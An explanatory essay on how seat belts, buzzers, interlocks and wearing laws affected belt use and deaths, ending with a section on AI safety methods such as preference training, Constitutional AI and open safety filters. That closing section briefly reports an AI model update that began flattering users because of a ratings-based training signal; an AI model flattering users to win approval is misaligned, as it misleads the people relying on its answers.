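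Even a driver with none of these mistaken beliefs could leave the belt off. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) argues that the risk of any one trip is too small to worry most people. It estimates a person's risk per trip at one in 3.5 million for a fatal accident and one in 100,000 for a disabling injury, meaning one that lasted beyond the day of the accident.

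On almost every trip, buckling up takes some effort and brings no visible benefit, since drivers who don't bother also arrive unharmed. People tend to repeat what has worked, so each safe trip without the belt strengthens the habit of leaving it off. Drivers hear about accidents, but the victims are other people. In surveys from several countries, 75 to 90% of drivers considered themselves better than average, which must make an accident seem even less likely to them.

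Slovic and his colleagues found the same indifference to small probabilities in an earlier experiment on insurance. People playing a farm management game could insure against five hazards. Each hazard had an expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) of $495, and each policy cost $500. Only 33% of players insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm, but 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. Standard economic theory predicts the opposite, because people should most want to insure against losses they could not afford.

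The players in the game had no real farms at stake, but real homeowners similarly bought little flood insurance, even when subsidies covered 90% of the premium. Making protection cheap may not persuade people to use it if they do not expect to need it.

The risk looks very different over a lifetime. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. The chance of completing one trip without a disabling injury is 1 − 1/100,000. To avoid injury for fifty years, a person must be lucky on all 40,000 trips, so the probability of at least one disabling injury is:

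1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 = about 33%

The same calculation for a fatal accident gives:

1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 = about 1.1%

Both calculations assume that every trip over fifty years carries the same risk. Deaths per mile had long been falling, so the results were probably too high for someone who started driving in 1978.

Even so, wearing a belt was clearly worth the effort. At two seconds a trip, fastening it 40,000 times takes about 22 hours. A belt that cuts the risk of death by 45% lowers the lifetime risk from about 1.1% to 0.6%. If each death takes away 40 years of life (an invented figure), the belt saves an average of about 75 days of life per driver. This comparison leaves out both the discomfort of wearing the belt and the injuries it prevents.

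### Whether the lifetime figures changed behavior

Slovic and colleagues tested the lifetime argument on 79 people, mostly students, recruited through an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. They randomly assigned each person to see either the single-trip or the lifetime probabilities. Only 4 of the 41 people who saw the single-trip figures (10%) expected to change their use of belts. Among those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear belts more often. In the lifetime group, 78% supported a law requiring belts or air bags, compared with 54% in the single-trip group.

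Besides showing the groups different numbers, the researchers told the single-trip group that wearing belts was "just not necessary" and the lifetime group that it was "quite important". Some participants may have agreed with what they had just read. The experiment also measured intentions, which the researchers warned might not last through many more safe trips.

Schwalm and Slovic then turned the argument into radio and television announcements. The announcer told Americans that over a lifetime of driving "one out of three of you will be injured seriously". This exaggerated the original estimate, which counted any injury that lasted into the next day.

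Researchers randomly assigned 285 people to eight groups and questioned them again a month later. Among those who received both the radio and television messages, 31% reported wearing belts more often, compared with 6% of those who received no message. Observed use also rose sharply, but the researchers could not attribute the rise to any particular message and suspected that the experiment itself, or the way they had observed people, was responsible. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, nevertheless cite the study as a sign that such messages can increase actual belt use, which its results do not establish.

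Waller and colleagues secretly recorded the belt use of people who believed they had joined a general health study. A parking attendant noted whether participants were wearing belts as they drove in and out. Four groups received messages about belts, including one based on the one-in-three figure, and two control groups received a message about heart disease and exercise. Over the next three weeks, participants telephoned up to fifteen times to hear their message again.

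The messages had no clear effect on the 234 people in the final analysis. Of those who arrived at the first meeting without a belt on, 29 of 84 in the belt-message groups (35%) wore one to the last meeting, compared with 12 of 49 in the control groups (24%). That gap could easily be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A large benefit should have shown up, since participants heard their message far more often, and probably more attentively, than people hear most advertisements.

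### Television campaigns

Campaigns aimed at the general public did no better. Fleischer (1972), in *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety*, evaluated belt announcements that American radio and television stations broadcast as a public service. From 22,000 vehicle observations and 2,000 telephone interviews, he concluded that they had little effect on belt use or attitudes. Stations may have run the free announcements when few people were watching or listening, which could explain the result.

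Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974) ran a better test in *A controlled study of the effect of television messages on safety belt use*. They used a television system, built for market research, that served households through two separate cables. They showed belt messages on one cable and used households on the other as a control group. News reports, local policing and other influences should have reached both groups about equally. They found no significant difference in belt use between drivers in the two groups.

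Schwalm and Slovic objected that the trial did not examine how viewers reacted to the messages, so it could not explain why the messages failed. The trial also tested only television. Both criticisms are fair, but neither changes the finding that the campaign failed.

*Promoting the use of seat belts* (Wessex Positive Health Team, 1980) describes six months of health education in Britain that included television, radio and the press. Front-seat belt use stayed at around 35%. It rose by up to 5% immediately after the campaigns, but the gains lasted only among women drivers.

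At least one voluntary effort had some success. Waller and colleagues mention an American community program in which observed belt use rose above 40%, about three times the national rate, though more than half of the people there still didn't wear belts.

### The buzzer and the ignition interlock

NHTSA also tried to make cars harder to use without a belt. From January 1972, new cars without automatic crash protection needed a warning light and buzzer. These came on for at least a minute if the car was in gear and someone in front was not wearing a belt. Drivers quickly learned to keep the belt buckled behind them or knot it so that it could not wind back into its reel.

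The ignition interlock was meant to stop these tricks. From August 1973, NHTSA required it in all cars of the 1974 model year. The engine would start only if the driver sat down first and then either buckled the belt or pulled it out more than four inches. Any front passenger's belt had to pass the same check. A warning sounded if someone unfastened a belt during the trip.

The table shows the share of drivers who wore some kind of belt in three studies summarized by the Transportation Research Board.

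| Study | No reminder | Buzzer and light | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental cars, 1973 | 23% | 49–51% | 56% |
| Cars in six urban areas, 1975 | 23% | 25–28% | 59% |
| Cars in 19 cities, 1976 | Not measured | About 28% | About 67% |

In ordinary traffic, belt use was roughly twice as high with the interlock as with the buzzer. Protection improved even more, because the share of drivers wearing both lap and shoulder belts in the six urban areas rose from 7% in 1973 cars to 48% in 1974 cars.

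The interlock was probably responsible for most of that increase, but part of it may have come from the one-piece three-point belt, which was also new in the 1974 models. In a later study at Phoenix airport, only 12.8% of people who rented 1975 and 1976 cars without a reminder wore their lap and shoulder belts, which suggests that the new belt did not raise use much by itself. Drivers at one airport may not represent the whole country.

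The buzzer worked much better in rental cars than in other cars, probably because people are less likely to tamper with a car they have rented for a few days. About a third of the renters in each group with a reminder or interlock said they would disconnect the system in their own car. NHTSA had this study before it required the interlock. The study showed no significant difference between the buzzer and the interlock, which gave the agency little reason to choose the more intrusive device.

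Many owners disconnected the interlock or found a way around it, and the early gains in belt use shrank. The device could detect whether the belt was buckled or pulled out, but not whether it lay across the driver's body.

### Why Congress banned the interlock

Within eighteen months of the interlock's introduction, Congress had forbidden NHTSA to require either an interlock or a continuous buzzer. People who disliked belts could ignore them in older cars, but they had to deal with the interlock every time they started the engine, even just to let it idle or move the car a few yards. According to Schwalm and Slovic, nearly 30% of drivers named it among the features they liked least in their new car.

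The Transportation Research Board also blames NHTSA for introducing the interlock quickly and without adequate field trials. No American state had a wearing law at the time, and many people doubted that belts did much good. But the public did not object to every safety requirement. In the 1978 survey, Americans preferred, by two to one, that the government require automatic crash protection rather than force people to wear belts with fines or devices such as the interlock.

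### The four-to-eight-second reminder

NHTSA replaced the interlock with a much weaker signal. In cars made after February 1975, a light came on for four to eight seconds when the driver switched on the ignition, whether or not the belt was fastened. If the driver had not buckled up, a chime also sounded for about as long.

Researchers tested the new signal in the Phoenix study, which used 818 rental cars and 5,429 observations. With an eight-second light and chime, 13.1% of drivers wore their belts, almost the same as the 12.8% without any reminder. Drivers could wait for the noise to stop. The Transportation Research Board found no evidence to justify the four-to-eight-second limit, which was still in force in 2004.

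A more persistent reminder would probably have worked better. In the earlier rental car study, about half of drivers wore belts when the buzzer could sound for a minute or more, though the two studies covered different drivers and belts. The most effective system in Phoenix added a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, and a check that the driver had sat down before fastening the belt.

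### Automatic belts

Another solution was to spare drivers the effort of fastening the belt. NHTSA required manufacturers to phase in automatic protection from the 1987 models, and at first they mainly used automatic belts. In the most popular design, a motor moved the shoulder belt along a track above the door and across the driver's chest.

Belt use rose in most surveys of cars with automatic shoulder belts, but drivers still had to fasten a separate lap belt by hand. In an earlier automatic design, people often left the lap belt unfastened because it was awkward to reach or they forgot it. Without it, they could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash.

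General Motors avoided this problem by attaching a three-point belt to the door, so that the belt wrapped around the driver when the door closed. But most people unlatched it to get out and then used it like an ordinary belt. Automatic belts were also cumbersome, unreliable, and hard to make as protective as an ordinary lap-and-shoulder belt. Manufacturers switched to air bags and brought back the ordinary belt, which drivers again had to fasten themselves.

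## What wearing laws did to belt use and to deaths

Laws that required people to wear belts worked much better than advice or buzzers had, though not equally well everywhere. By mid-1990, 40 countries had such laws. Daytime wearing ranged from over 90% in Britain, West Germany and parts of Australia to under 40% in some American states. These figures come from the traffic researcher Leonard Evans's chapter on belt laws at Science Serving Society. Evans also calculated how many deaths a given rise in wearing should prevent.

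### Victoria, 1970

Malawi and the Ivory Coast appear to have had wearing laws before Victoria did, but they had few cars. In September 1969 a committee of Victoria's parliament recommended making belts compulsory because it was convinced that many people would not wear them however much education they received. The resulting law applied only to seats that had a belt, and carried a fine of $20. *Compulsory Wearing of Seat Belts* (McLean, 1973) collects the first reports on how the law worked.

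The authorities allowed about a month of public education before they enforced the law. Observers measured belt use every week at one Melbourne junction. It fell gradually during that month, rose again when the authorities announced that enforcement was starting, and then stayed steady for the rest of the year.

Observers also checked belt use in about 94,000 cars across the state, at the times of day when most accidents happened. Of the drivers who had a three-point belt, 75% wore it in Melbourne and 64% in the country. Many cars still had no such belt, so only 55% of all drivers in Melbourne and 42% in the country wore one.

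Drivers' own accounts were much less reliable than these counts. In accident reports, 93% of drivers whose cars had belts claimed to have been wearing them. Investigators checked 60 cases from a hospital in outer Melbourne in which somebody had reported that an injured or dead person was belted, and found reasonable evidence of belt use in only 36. In five cases the car had no belts. Such false reports make belts look less effective than they are by counting unbelted victims as belted.

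The law also required belts to be "properly adjusted", but when interviewers stopped drivers in Melbourne, only 13.5% of those in three-point belts were wearing them correctly. The rest had left them loose or twisted, or had the buckle too far from the hip. Even so, about three-quarters of the drivers interviewed agreed with the law. Among those who said they always wore a belt, 46% gave safety as their main reason and 21% gave the law.

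Seat belt wearing continued to rise after the first year. Andreassend (1976), in *Victoria and the Seat Belt Law, 1971 On*, puts it at around 90% in Victoria, and *Reduction in road fatalities and injuries after legislation* (1979) gives the same figure for Australia in 1977. But BITRE, the Australian government's transport research bureau, found that wearing took decades to become almost universal after the law required it. One of its survey series covers all occupants, so slow progress among passengers may explain part of the difference.

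### Britain, 1983

Britain's seat belt law took effect on 31 January 1983, and belt use rose from about 40% to over 90%. The Department of Transport recorded belt use at 55 sites before and after, so the size of the increase is better established than in most countries. Some of the increase came shortly before the law took effect, as often happens, because people had heard about the law in the news or were unsure when it began.

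British police enforced the law lightly, and Evans attributes compliance to favorable media coverage and public acceptance instead. The Republic of Ireland made belts compulsory in February 1979, but wearing stayed below 50%, while in Northern Ireland, where the British law applied, it passed 90%. The two populations had much in common, so a law's success evidently depends on how a government introduces and supports it.

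Publicity can raise belt use once a law exists. In Elmira, New York, a publicity campaign after the state's law raised belt use from 49% to 77%. In Britain, health education before the law had left belt use at about 35%. Telling people that the law requires something may therefore work better than only advising them to do it.

### Germany before and after the fine

West Germany made wearing seat belts compulsory in 1976 but did not fine drivers who ignored the rule. New cars had come with belts since January 1974, and road safety campaigns had promoted them. According to the DPMA, many people still objected to the law as a restriction of their freedom or doubted that belts did much good.

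On 1 August 1984, West Germany introduced a fine of 40 marks, about 14 US dollars at the time, for not wearing a seat belt. The DPMA reports that belt use then rose from around 60% to over 90%. Evans gives a similar rise, from 58% to 92%, after a smaller one from 32% to 50% when the law began in 1976. He dates the rise after the fine to 1985, which may be when observers next counted belt use.

The legal duty to wear a belt, without a fine, led about one in four of the people who had been riding unbelted (18 of every 68) to start wearing one. The fine later led about four in five of those still unbelted (34 of every 42) to do the same, even though they were presumably more stubborn, having already ignored the law for eight years.

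Germany is especially good evidence for the effect of a penalty because little else changed. The belts were the same, the drivers were mostly the same, and the law already required them to wear belts. More cars had belts each year as old ones left the road, but this change was too gradual to explain a jump of 34 percentage points in belt use, which had risen only 8 points in the previous eight years. News coverage of the fine probably contributed, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the fine itself.

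A fine of 40 marks was tiny compared with the harm a belt could prevent. But drivers tended to ignore the danger of a crash because it was so small on any one trip, and a fine was much more likely. If police fined an unbelted driver once in every 2,000 trips (an invented figure), someone making 800 trips a year would be fined about every two and a half years. At the American injury rate that Slovic and his colleagues used, the same driver could expect a disabling injury once in 125 years. The fine would still have cost an average of only 0.02 marks per trip, so drivers were probably not making an exact calculation. The fine may also have convinced them that the government was serious about a rule it had let them ignore.

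Japan similarly required people to wear seat belts from December 1971 and increased the penalty in September 1985. Belt use eventually passed 90% after that increase.

Switzerland made wearing seat belts compulsory in January 1976. The requirement ended after October 1977, following a voters' petition and a court case, and a new law took effect in November 1980. Evans finds a clear effect each time the law changed.

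### How American states came to legislate

New York's law of December 1984 came fourteen years after Victoria's. It covered the front seats and carried a $50 fine. AAA Northeast, a motoring club, dates it to 1 January 1985, probably because police began issuing fines then.

Evans cites two explanations that the researchers B. J. Campbell and F. A. Campbell gave for the delay. First, few leaders in traffic safety asked for a law requiring belt use. In the late 1960s the new federal safety agency issued 17 standards for state highway safety programs, and none of them concerned belt use. The Department of Transportation did not publicly endorse wearing laws until 1984.

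The other explanation is the long dispute over air bags and other automatic protection. Many safety advocates wanted equipment that worked whether or not people cooperated, and some feared that wearing laws would give manufacturers an excuse not to install it. Two former heads of the federal safety agency, William Haddon and Joan Claybrook, were among those who obstructed wearing laws. Yet an early study had found that an air bag alone was only about half as effective at preventing deaths as the lap-and-shoulder belts already in new cars.

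The same dispute eventually helped wearing laws pass. The Reagan administration had canceled the requirement for automatic protection, insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for them. In July 1984 the Department of Transportation restored the requirement but said it would drop it if states with two-thirds of the country's population passed adequate wearing laws by April 1989. Car manufacturers that did not want to install air bags now had a strong commercial reason to support laws that made their customers wear belts.

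By mid-1990, 34 states had wearing laws, but many of the laws did not meet the department's conditions, and automatic protection became compulsory anyway. Voters in Massachusetts, Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon had repealed their states' laws, but all four later passed new ones.

Evans argues that a national dislike of being told what to do does not explain the American delay, since the United States moved early on child seats. Tennessee required them from January 1978, mainly because two pediatricians had campaigned for the law, and by June 1985 every state had a similar one. Many countries with wearing laws for adults still had none for children. In Victoria, too, a few individuals, mostly doctors, had done much to get the law passed. Attitudes still mattered, as the four repeals show, but they did not predetermine which places would legislate.

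New Hampshire is now the only state that does not require adults to wear belts. A law it passed in 1999 covers drivers and passengers under 18.

### Primary and secondary enforcement

Many American laws allowed only secondary enforcement, which meant that police could stop an unbelted driver only for another offense, such as speeding or a broken light. Under primary enforcement, they could stop the car for the unworn belt alone. An otherwise careful driver who didn't wear a belt therefore had much less to fear from a secondary law.

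Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, measured the difference with yearly data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. Because states adopted their laws in different years, Cohen and Einav could compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes in those that had not. This removed the effects of lasting differences between states and of national trends. A secondary law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and a primary law by about 22.

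National seat belt use was then 68%, and 34 states had secondary enforcement. Cohen and Einav estimated that switching all of them to primary enforcement would raise national use to about 77% and save 500 to 1,200 lives a year.

Studies of deaths point the same way. One that Evans cites found that deaths among the people covered fell by 6.8% in states with secondary enforcement and 9.9% in states with primary enforcement. Between 1998 and 2019, another 21 states changed from secondary to primary enforcement, which gave researchers many more cases to study. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reproduced Cohen and Einav's original results, then added those 22 years of data. Its updated estimate is that primary laws reduce occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, as quoted in the original study's entry at FORRT, a project that tracks replications of research.

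Primary laws work better when police enforce them. In North Carolina, which already had a primary law, belt use rose further when enforcement increased. In the United States, belt use usually jumped just after a law took effect and then fell part of the way back, presumably as drivers learned that police rarely fined anyone.

### From wearing rates to deaths

Suppose that 1,000 drivers a year have crashes that would kill them without a belt, and that belts save 41% of the drivers who wear them. If 20% wear belts, 82 of the 1,000 survive and 918 die. If 40% wear them, 164 survive and 836 die, so deaths fall by 8.9%.

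Evans's simple formula gives the same result for any change in wearing:

F = E(uf − ui)/(1 − E ui)

F is the fraction by which deaths fall, E is the belt's when-used effectiveness, and ui and uf are the initial and final wearing rates. The top of the fraction is the additional share of drivers whom belts save. The bottom is the share who were dying before the change. For a rise from 20% to 40%:

F = 0.41 × 0.20/(1 − 0.41 × 0.20) = 0.082/0.918 = 8.9%

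The formula wrongly assumes that belted and unbelted drivers crash equally often. Before Michigan had a wearing law, researchers photographed drivers, noted who was belted, and used the license plates to look up their crashes and traffic violations. Evans combined these results with national records of fatal crashes. In seven comparisons, unbelted drivers had 28% to 86% more crashes or violations than belted ones, with an average of 53%.

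The drivers who start wearing belts first therefore tend to be the ones who need them least. Evans calls this selective recruitment. To allow for it, he imagined all drivers lined up from the most to the least willing to wear a belt, with the crash rate rising steadily along the line. As wearing increases, each new wearer is a slightly more dangerous driver than the last. The corrected formula is:

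F = E(uf − ui)[1 + k(ui² + ui uf + uf²)] / [1 + k − E ui(1 + k ui²)]

k measures how strongly crash rates rise along the line. If they did not rise, k would be zero and the formula would reduce to the simple one. The Michigan wearing rate of 14% and the 53% difference in crashes give k = 0.4692. With that value, the least willing driver has about 2.4 times the crash rate of the most willing.

For the same rise from 20% to 40%, the top of the corrected formula is:

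0.41 × 0.20 × [1 + 0.4692 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.16)] = 0.0928

The bottom is:

1.4692 − 0.41 × 0.20 × (1 + 0.4692 × 0.04) = 1.3857

The correction lowers the estimated reduction in deaths from 8.9% to 6.7%. At high wearing rates it raises the estimate, because the last people to buckle up have the most crashes. An increase in belt use from 80% to 100% would reduce deaths by 17%, compared with 12% by the simple formula.

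The German fine therefore probably mattered even more for deaths than for belt use. By the corrected formula, the legal duty to wear a belt, without a fine, would have reduced driver deaths by about 7%, and the later rise in belt use from 58% to 92% would have reduced them by another 21%. These figures are calculated rather than based on counts of German deaths, and they assume that German drivers differed from one another in the same way as drivers in Michigan.

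The next table compares the formula with reductions that researchers estimated from death records. All its figures come from Evans.

| Law | Wearing before and after | Fall in deaths by the corrected formula | Fall estimated from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1983 | 40% to 90% | 26% | 20% |
| US states, all wearing laws | 16% to 45% | 9.7% | 6 to 9% |
| US states, secondary enforcement | 16% to 40% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
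| US states, primary enforcement | 16% to 55% | 13.6% | 9.9% |

The formula is roughly right but predicts too large a fall in deaths each time. Evans thinks the main reason is that observers count belt use in daylight, while many fatal crashes happen at night, when fewer people wear belts. If the true British wearing rates were a tenth lower than the daytime ones, the predicted fall would drop from 26% to 21%, close to the actual result.

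Such small reductions are hard to see in one state's figures. A typical American law prevented well under a tenth of the deaths among the people it covered, who were only some of the road users killed. In a state with a few hundred such deaths a year, chance alone could hide the effect. Supporters had promised much larger reductions, and when these did not appear, some critics concluded that the laws had failed.

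### Deaths in Victoria and Britain

Victoria was the only Australian state with a wearing law for the first nine months of 1971, so researchers could use the rest of the country for comparison. Deaths among vehicle occupants in Victoria's metropolitan area fell by 24% from the same months of 1970, according to one of the reports in McLean. In the metropolitan areas of the other states they fell by 3%. If Victoria would otherwise have followed the others, the law reduced deaths by:

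1 − 0.76/0.97 = about 22%

The full analysis put the reduction at 21%. It made comparisons with other road users and other states, and considered the effects of a recession and a newspaper safety campaign. The reduction outside the metropolitan area was 10%, which could have been due to chance. Country drivers wore belts less often, and their accidents were more severe.

Even 21% may be somewhat too high. By Evans's corrected formula, a rise in belt wearing from zero to Melbourne's 55% would reduce driver deaths by about 17%, and the actual rise was smaller because some drivers already wore belts before the law. The 21% figure may be higher because belts worked better than average in slower city crashes, or because of chance. A separate estimate for front seats across the state was 12%.

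*The effects of seat belt legislation on road traffic injuries* (1977) claims a much larger benefit, a reduction of about a third in deaths and injuries among car occupants in crashes. A reduction that large was not possible in the first year, when only about half of drivers wore belts. It would be about right if belt use had risen from zero to 90%, but the law added no protection for people who were already wearing belts.

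Two other Australian findings make it more likely that belts, rather than a general improvement in road safety, caused the fall. Victoria's law at first exempted children under eight, few of whom wore belts, and they did not see the improvement that other passengers did. In South Australia, Crinion, Foldvary and Lane, in *The effect on casualties of a compulsory seat belt wearing law*, found that the death rate among people in accidents fell by 7.5% after the state's wearing law. The whole reduction was among people in cars from 1967 or later, which had to have belts when new.

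Britain's law was a larger test because it covered more than 16 million cars at once. Deaths among the people covered were 23% lower in the eleven months after the law than in the eleven months before it. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin, two statisticians who had not worked on the law, used earlier monthly trends to estimate how many people would have died without it. Compared with that estimate, deaths were 18% lower among drivers and 25% lower among front passengers, or about 20% lower for both groups together. A study of 15 hospitals found that 25% fewer car occupants needed admission to a ward.

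### Whether belted drivers took more risks

Peltzman's better-known argument, from 1975, was that safety equipment might not reduce deaths overall. Driving fast saves time but makes a crash more likely. Because a belt makes a crash less dangerous to the driver, a driver wearing one may choose to drive faster. Pedestrians and cyclists would then face more risk, with no protection from the belt.

For example, suppose a belt reduces a driver's risk of death in a crash by 41%, and belted drivers respond by having 10% more crashes. The driver's risk of death falls to 0.59 × 1.10, or about 65% of what it was, but pedestrians face 10% more crashes. Peltzman's theory can therefore hold even if drivers keep some of the benefit, and a law could save drivers while killing other people.

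The British geographer John Adams applied this argument to wearing laws, claiming in 1985 that they encouraged drivers to take more risks, which greatly reduced the benefit to belted people and increased the danger to everyone else. He pointed out that the reductions supporters had promised had not appeared. He also argued that other changes could explain the fall in British deaths. To support this, he used a statistical model that fitted the trend in all road deaths without giving the law any effect. The psychologist Gerald Wilde had gone further in 1982, proposing that each driver has a fixed target level of risk and responds to any safety measure by changing how they drive until risk returns to that level.

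Harvey and Durbin's results gave Adams's argument some support. After the British law, deaths rose by 8% among pedestrians, 13% among cyclists and 27% among rear passengers, none of whom had to wear belts. The increase among rear passengers was very unlikely to be due to chance, and the other two increases were of borderline statistical significance.

Harvey and Durbin could not explain the increases in deaths, but they were reluctant to blame more dangerous driving because serious injuries did not follow the same pattern. More reckless driving should have raised injuries along with deaths, but pedestrian injuries were almost unchanged, and the small increases among cyclists and rear passengers could easily have been chance. Some of the extra deaths in the back probably occurred because people who did not want to wear a belt moved to the rear seat. This cannot explain the extra deaths of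 pedestrians and cyclists, which remain the best evidence for Adams's view. But American studies that combined all the states with laws found no increase in risk to people the laws did not cover.

Evans also answers Adams with arithmetic. If a belt prevents 42% of deaths in a crash, a driver who starts wearing one must have severe crashes 72% more often to face the same risk as before, because 1/(1 − 0.42) is 1.72. Insurers would have noticed even a fifth of that increase when belt use rose sharply. The argument convincingly rebuts the claim that drivers cancel the whole benefit, but a rise of a few percent in severe crashes could still go unnoticed.

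Researchers also observed how people drove. One group compared how closely drivers followed the car ahead in Michigan, where 14% wore belts without a law, and Ontario, where 51% wore them under one. They found no sign that drivers who buckled up because of the law took more risks. Another group measured speeds, following distances, turns and responses to yellow lights in Newfoundland before and after its law, with Nova Scotia for comparison, and found no increase in risk-taking. In England, drivers took sharp curves more slowly several months after the law than they had a year earlier.

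In an experiment, volunteers drove go-karts around a track with and without belts. The researchers reported that people who put on a belt partway through sped up. Evans interprets their data differently, because most of the increase came several laps after people put on the belt, and everyone was getting faster with practice. He thinks any effect on speed was no more than about 2% in either direction. He also doubts that we can learn much about ordinary traffic from people driving go-karts at 20 km/h.

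Adams also claimed that motorcyclists rode more carefully after states repealed helmet laws, and that repeal therefore did not increase deaths. About half of American states repealed their laws from 1976 onward, and motorcyclist deaths in those states rose by about 25% compared with states that kept theirs. Any extra care by riders fell far short of making up for the lost protection of helmets.

Cohen and Einav tested Peltzman's theory using actual rates of belt use. Simply comparing belt use with deaths can mislead, because people may buckle up more when driving is dangerous. Dangerous states or years would then have both higher belt use and more deaths, which could make belts appear harmful. To avoid this, Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in belt use that resulted from the laws. This method works if the laws affected deaths only by changing belt use.

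Each percentage-point increase in belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not change by a statistically significant amount. Cohen and Einav repeated some earlier analyses that had appeared to support Peltzman, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for drivers choosing to wear belts in response to danger.

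They still estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save only 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536. Selective recruitment and slightly riskier driving could each explain part of the gap. Together, the studies rule out risk compensation large enough to cancel the benefit of belts, but they don't rule out a slight increase in danger to others.

### What delay cost

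Ronan blames Ford's retreat for 200,000 deaths. This figure is based on a Ford estimate that general adoption of belts would cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 20,000. That reduction of 20,000 a year is multiplied by ten years of delay.

This would require half of everyone killed on the roads, pedestrians included, to survive because of belts. Even if every driver had worn a three-point belt, driver deaths would have fallen by only about 41%. And when American cars did have belts, about 14% of drivers wore them. By Evans's corrected formula, that reduces driver deaths by only:

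0.41 × 0.14 × (1 + 0.4692 × 0.14²)/1.4692 = 3.9%

If the same reduction had applied to all 40,000 deaths, belts in every car would have saved about 1,600 lives a year, or 16,000 in ten years. The real number would have been lower, because many victims were not in cars, the belts of 1956 were lap belts, which were less effective than later designs, and old cars without belts would have stayed on the road for years.

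In Ronan's defense, a longer campaign by Ford might have persuaded more people to wear their belts, as many Swedes did without a law. But even if 40% had worn them, deaths would have fallen by 12%, saving at most 48,000 lives over the decade. NHTSA estimates that all vehicle safety technology saved just 115 lives in 1960, when few people used belts.

The later delay in passing wearing laws is easier to measure because most cars had belts by then. Evans cites an estimate that American wearing laws prevented 239 deaths in 1984, rising to 2,956 in 1988 as more states passed them. The total over the five years was about 8,600. If the laws had begun to spread in 1978, soon after Ontario and Quebec adopted theirs, they would have saved over 8,000 people before 1984.

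Evans calculates that delay led to about 50,000 American deaths over the six years from 1978 to 1983, because belt use at British or Australian rates would have saved 8,300 lives a year compared with the rates before the laws. That assumes belt use in the United States would have reached about 90% almost immediately. American laws of the 1980s typically raised it to only about 45%, so the lower figure of 8,000 is a more realistic estimate of the lives similar laws would have saved in those years.

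## How far free AI training methods, filters and content marking are used

AI developers can copy many safety methods as freely as car makers could copy Bohlin's belt. They can train models on human preferences or written principles, run separate filters over requests and answers, and mark AI-made content so that others can recognize it. Developers of commercial assistants adopted preference training without any law requiring it. Content marking spread unevenly until China, the EU and California began to require it. Nobody seems to have counted how many developers use filters.

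### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If someone then types a question, the model may answer it or continue with more questions, since its training text contains both. Preference training makes it behave like an assistant. People pick the better of two answers, many times over, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

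The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. Training sets the scores so that these probabilities fit the choices people made. If people consistently prefer a refusal to instructions for making a poison, the refusal gets the higher score and the assistant learns to refuse.

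Having people compare answers is slow and expensive. In Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, a model makes many of the comparisons by checking answers against written principles. *OneShield* (2025), a paper on a system of AI safeguards, describes the method as a way to build ethical and safe behavior into the model itself.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method of preference training in 2017, and Anthropic described Constitutional AI in 2022. Preference training probably spread so quickly because it makes a model much more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a small model with this training to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The safety gains were smaller. The trained models wrote slightly less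 toxic text but were no less biased.

The training was also cheap. For the largest model, it took about 1.6% as much computing as the original training of GPT-3, plus pay for about 40 contractors. Scores on some standard language tests fell, which the paper calls an alignment tax, but mixing in some of the original training text greatly reduced the drop. The training was therefore a net gain for a company selling an assistant.

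OpenAI used preference training for ChatGPT in 2022, and its competitors use versions of it too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes a stage of training for helpfulness and harmlessness in its 2025 report on its R1 model. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its principles and said that it uses them at several stages of training. These examples cover only leading developers. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the thousands of smaller models have had such training, or how much of it was aimed at safety.

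Developers can also use preference training for purposes that have little to do with safety. It trains a model to give responses that people approve of, and people often approve of agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Filters that anyone can download

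A filter is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. *GuardReasoner* (2025), a paper on filters, distinguishes older statistical filters, closed commercial services, and open filters that anyone can download. Meta released the first version of its open filter, Llama Guard, in 2023.

A product that uses Llama Guard sends it each request along with a list of risk categories. The filter labels the request as safe or gives the risk category it falls under. If the request passes, the main model writes an answer, and the filter checks the answer too before the user sees it. The product's developer decides what happens to flagged text.

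OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reasons about whether a text breaks a policy that the product's developer writes. The developer can change the policy without retraining the filter. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard takes more time and computing power than an ordinary filter.

Even an ordinary filter costs something to run. The computing needed for each token (a word or part of a word) grows roughly with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Suppose a user sends 500 tokens and gets 500 back from a model with 70 billion parameters. A filter with 8 billion parameters reads the request once, then reads the request and the answer together, which makes 1,500 tokens. The extra computing is:

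(8 × 1,500)/(70 × 1,000) = about 17%

The smallest Llama Guard has 1 billion parameters and would add only about 2% to the computation of a large main model. But if the main model has just 8 billion parameters, a filter of the same size adds 150%. The actual increase is somewhat smaller, since a model reads tokens more efficiently than it writes them. Still, a free filter adds proportionally the most computation for developers who run small models.

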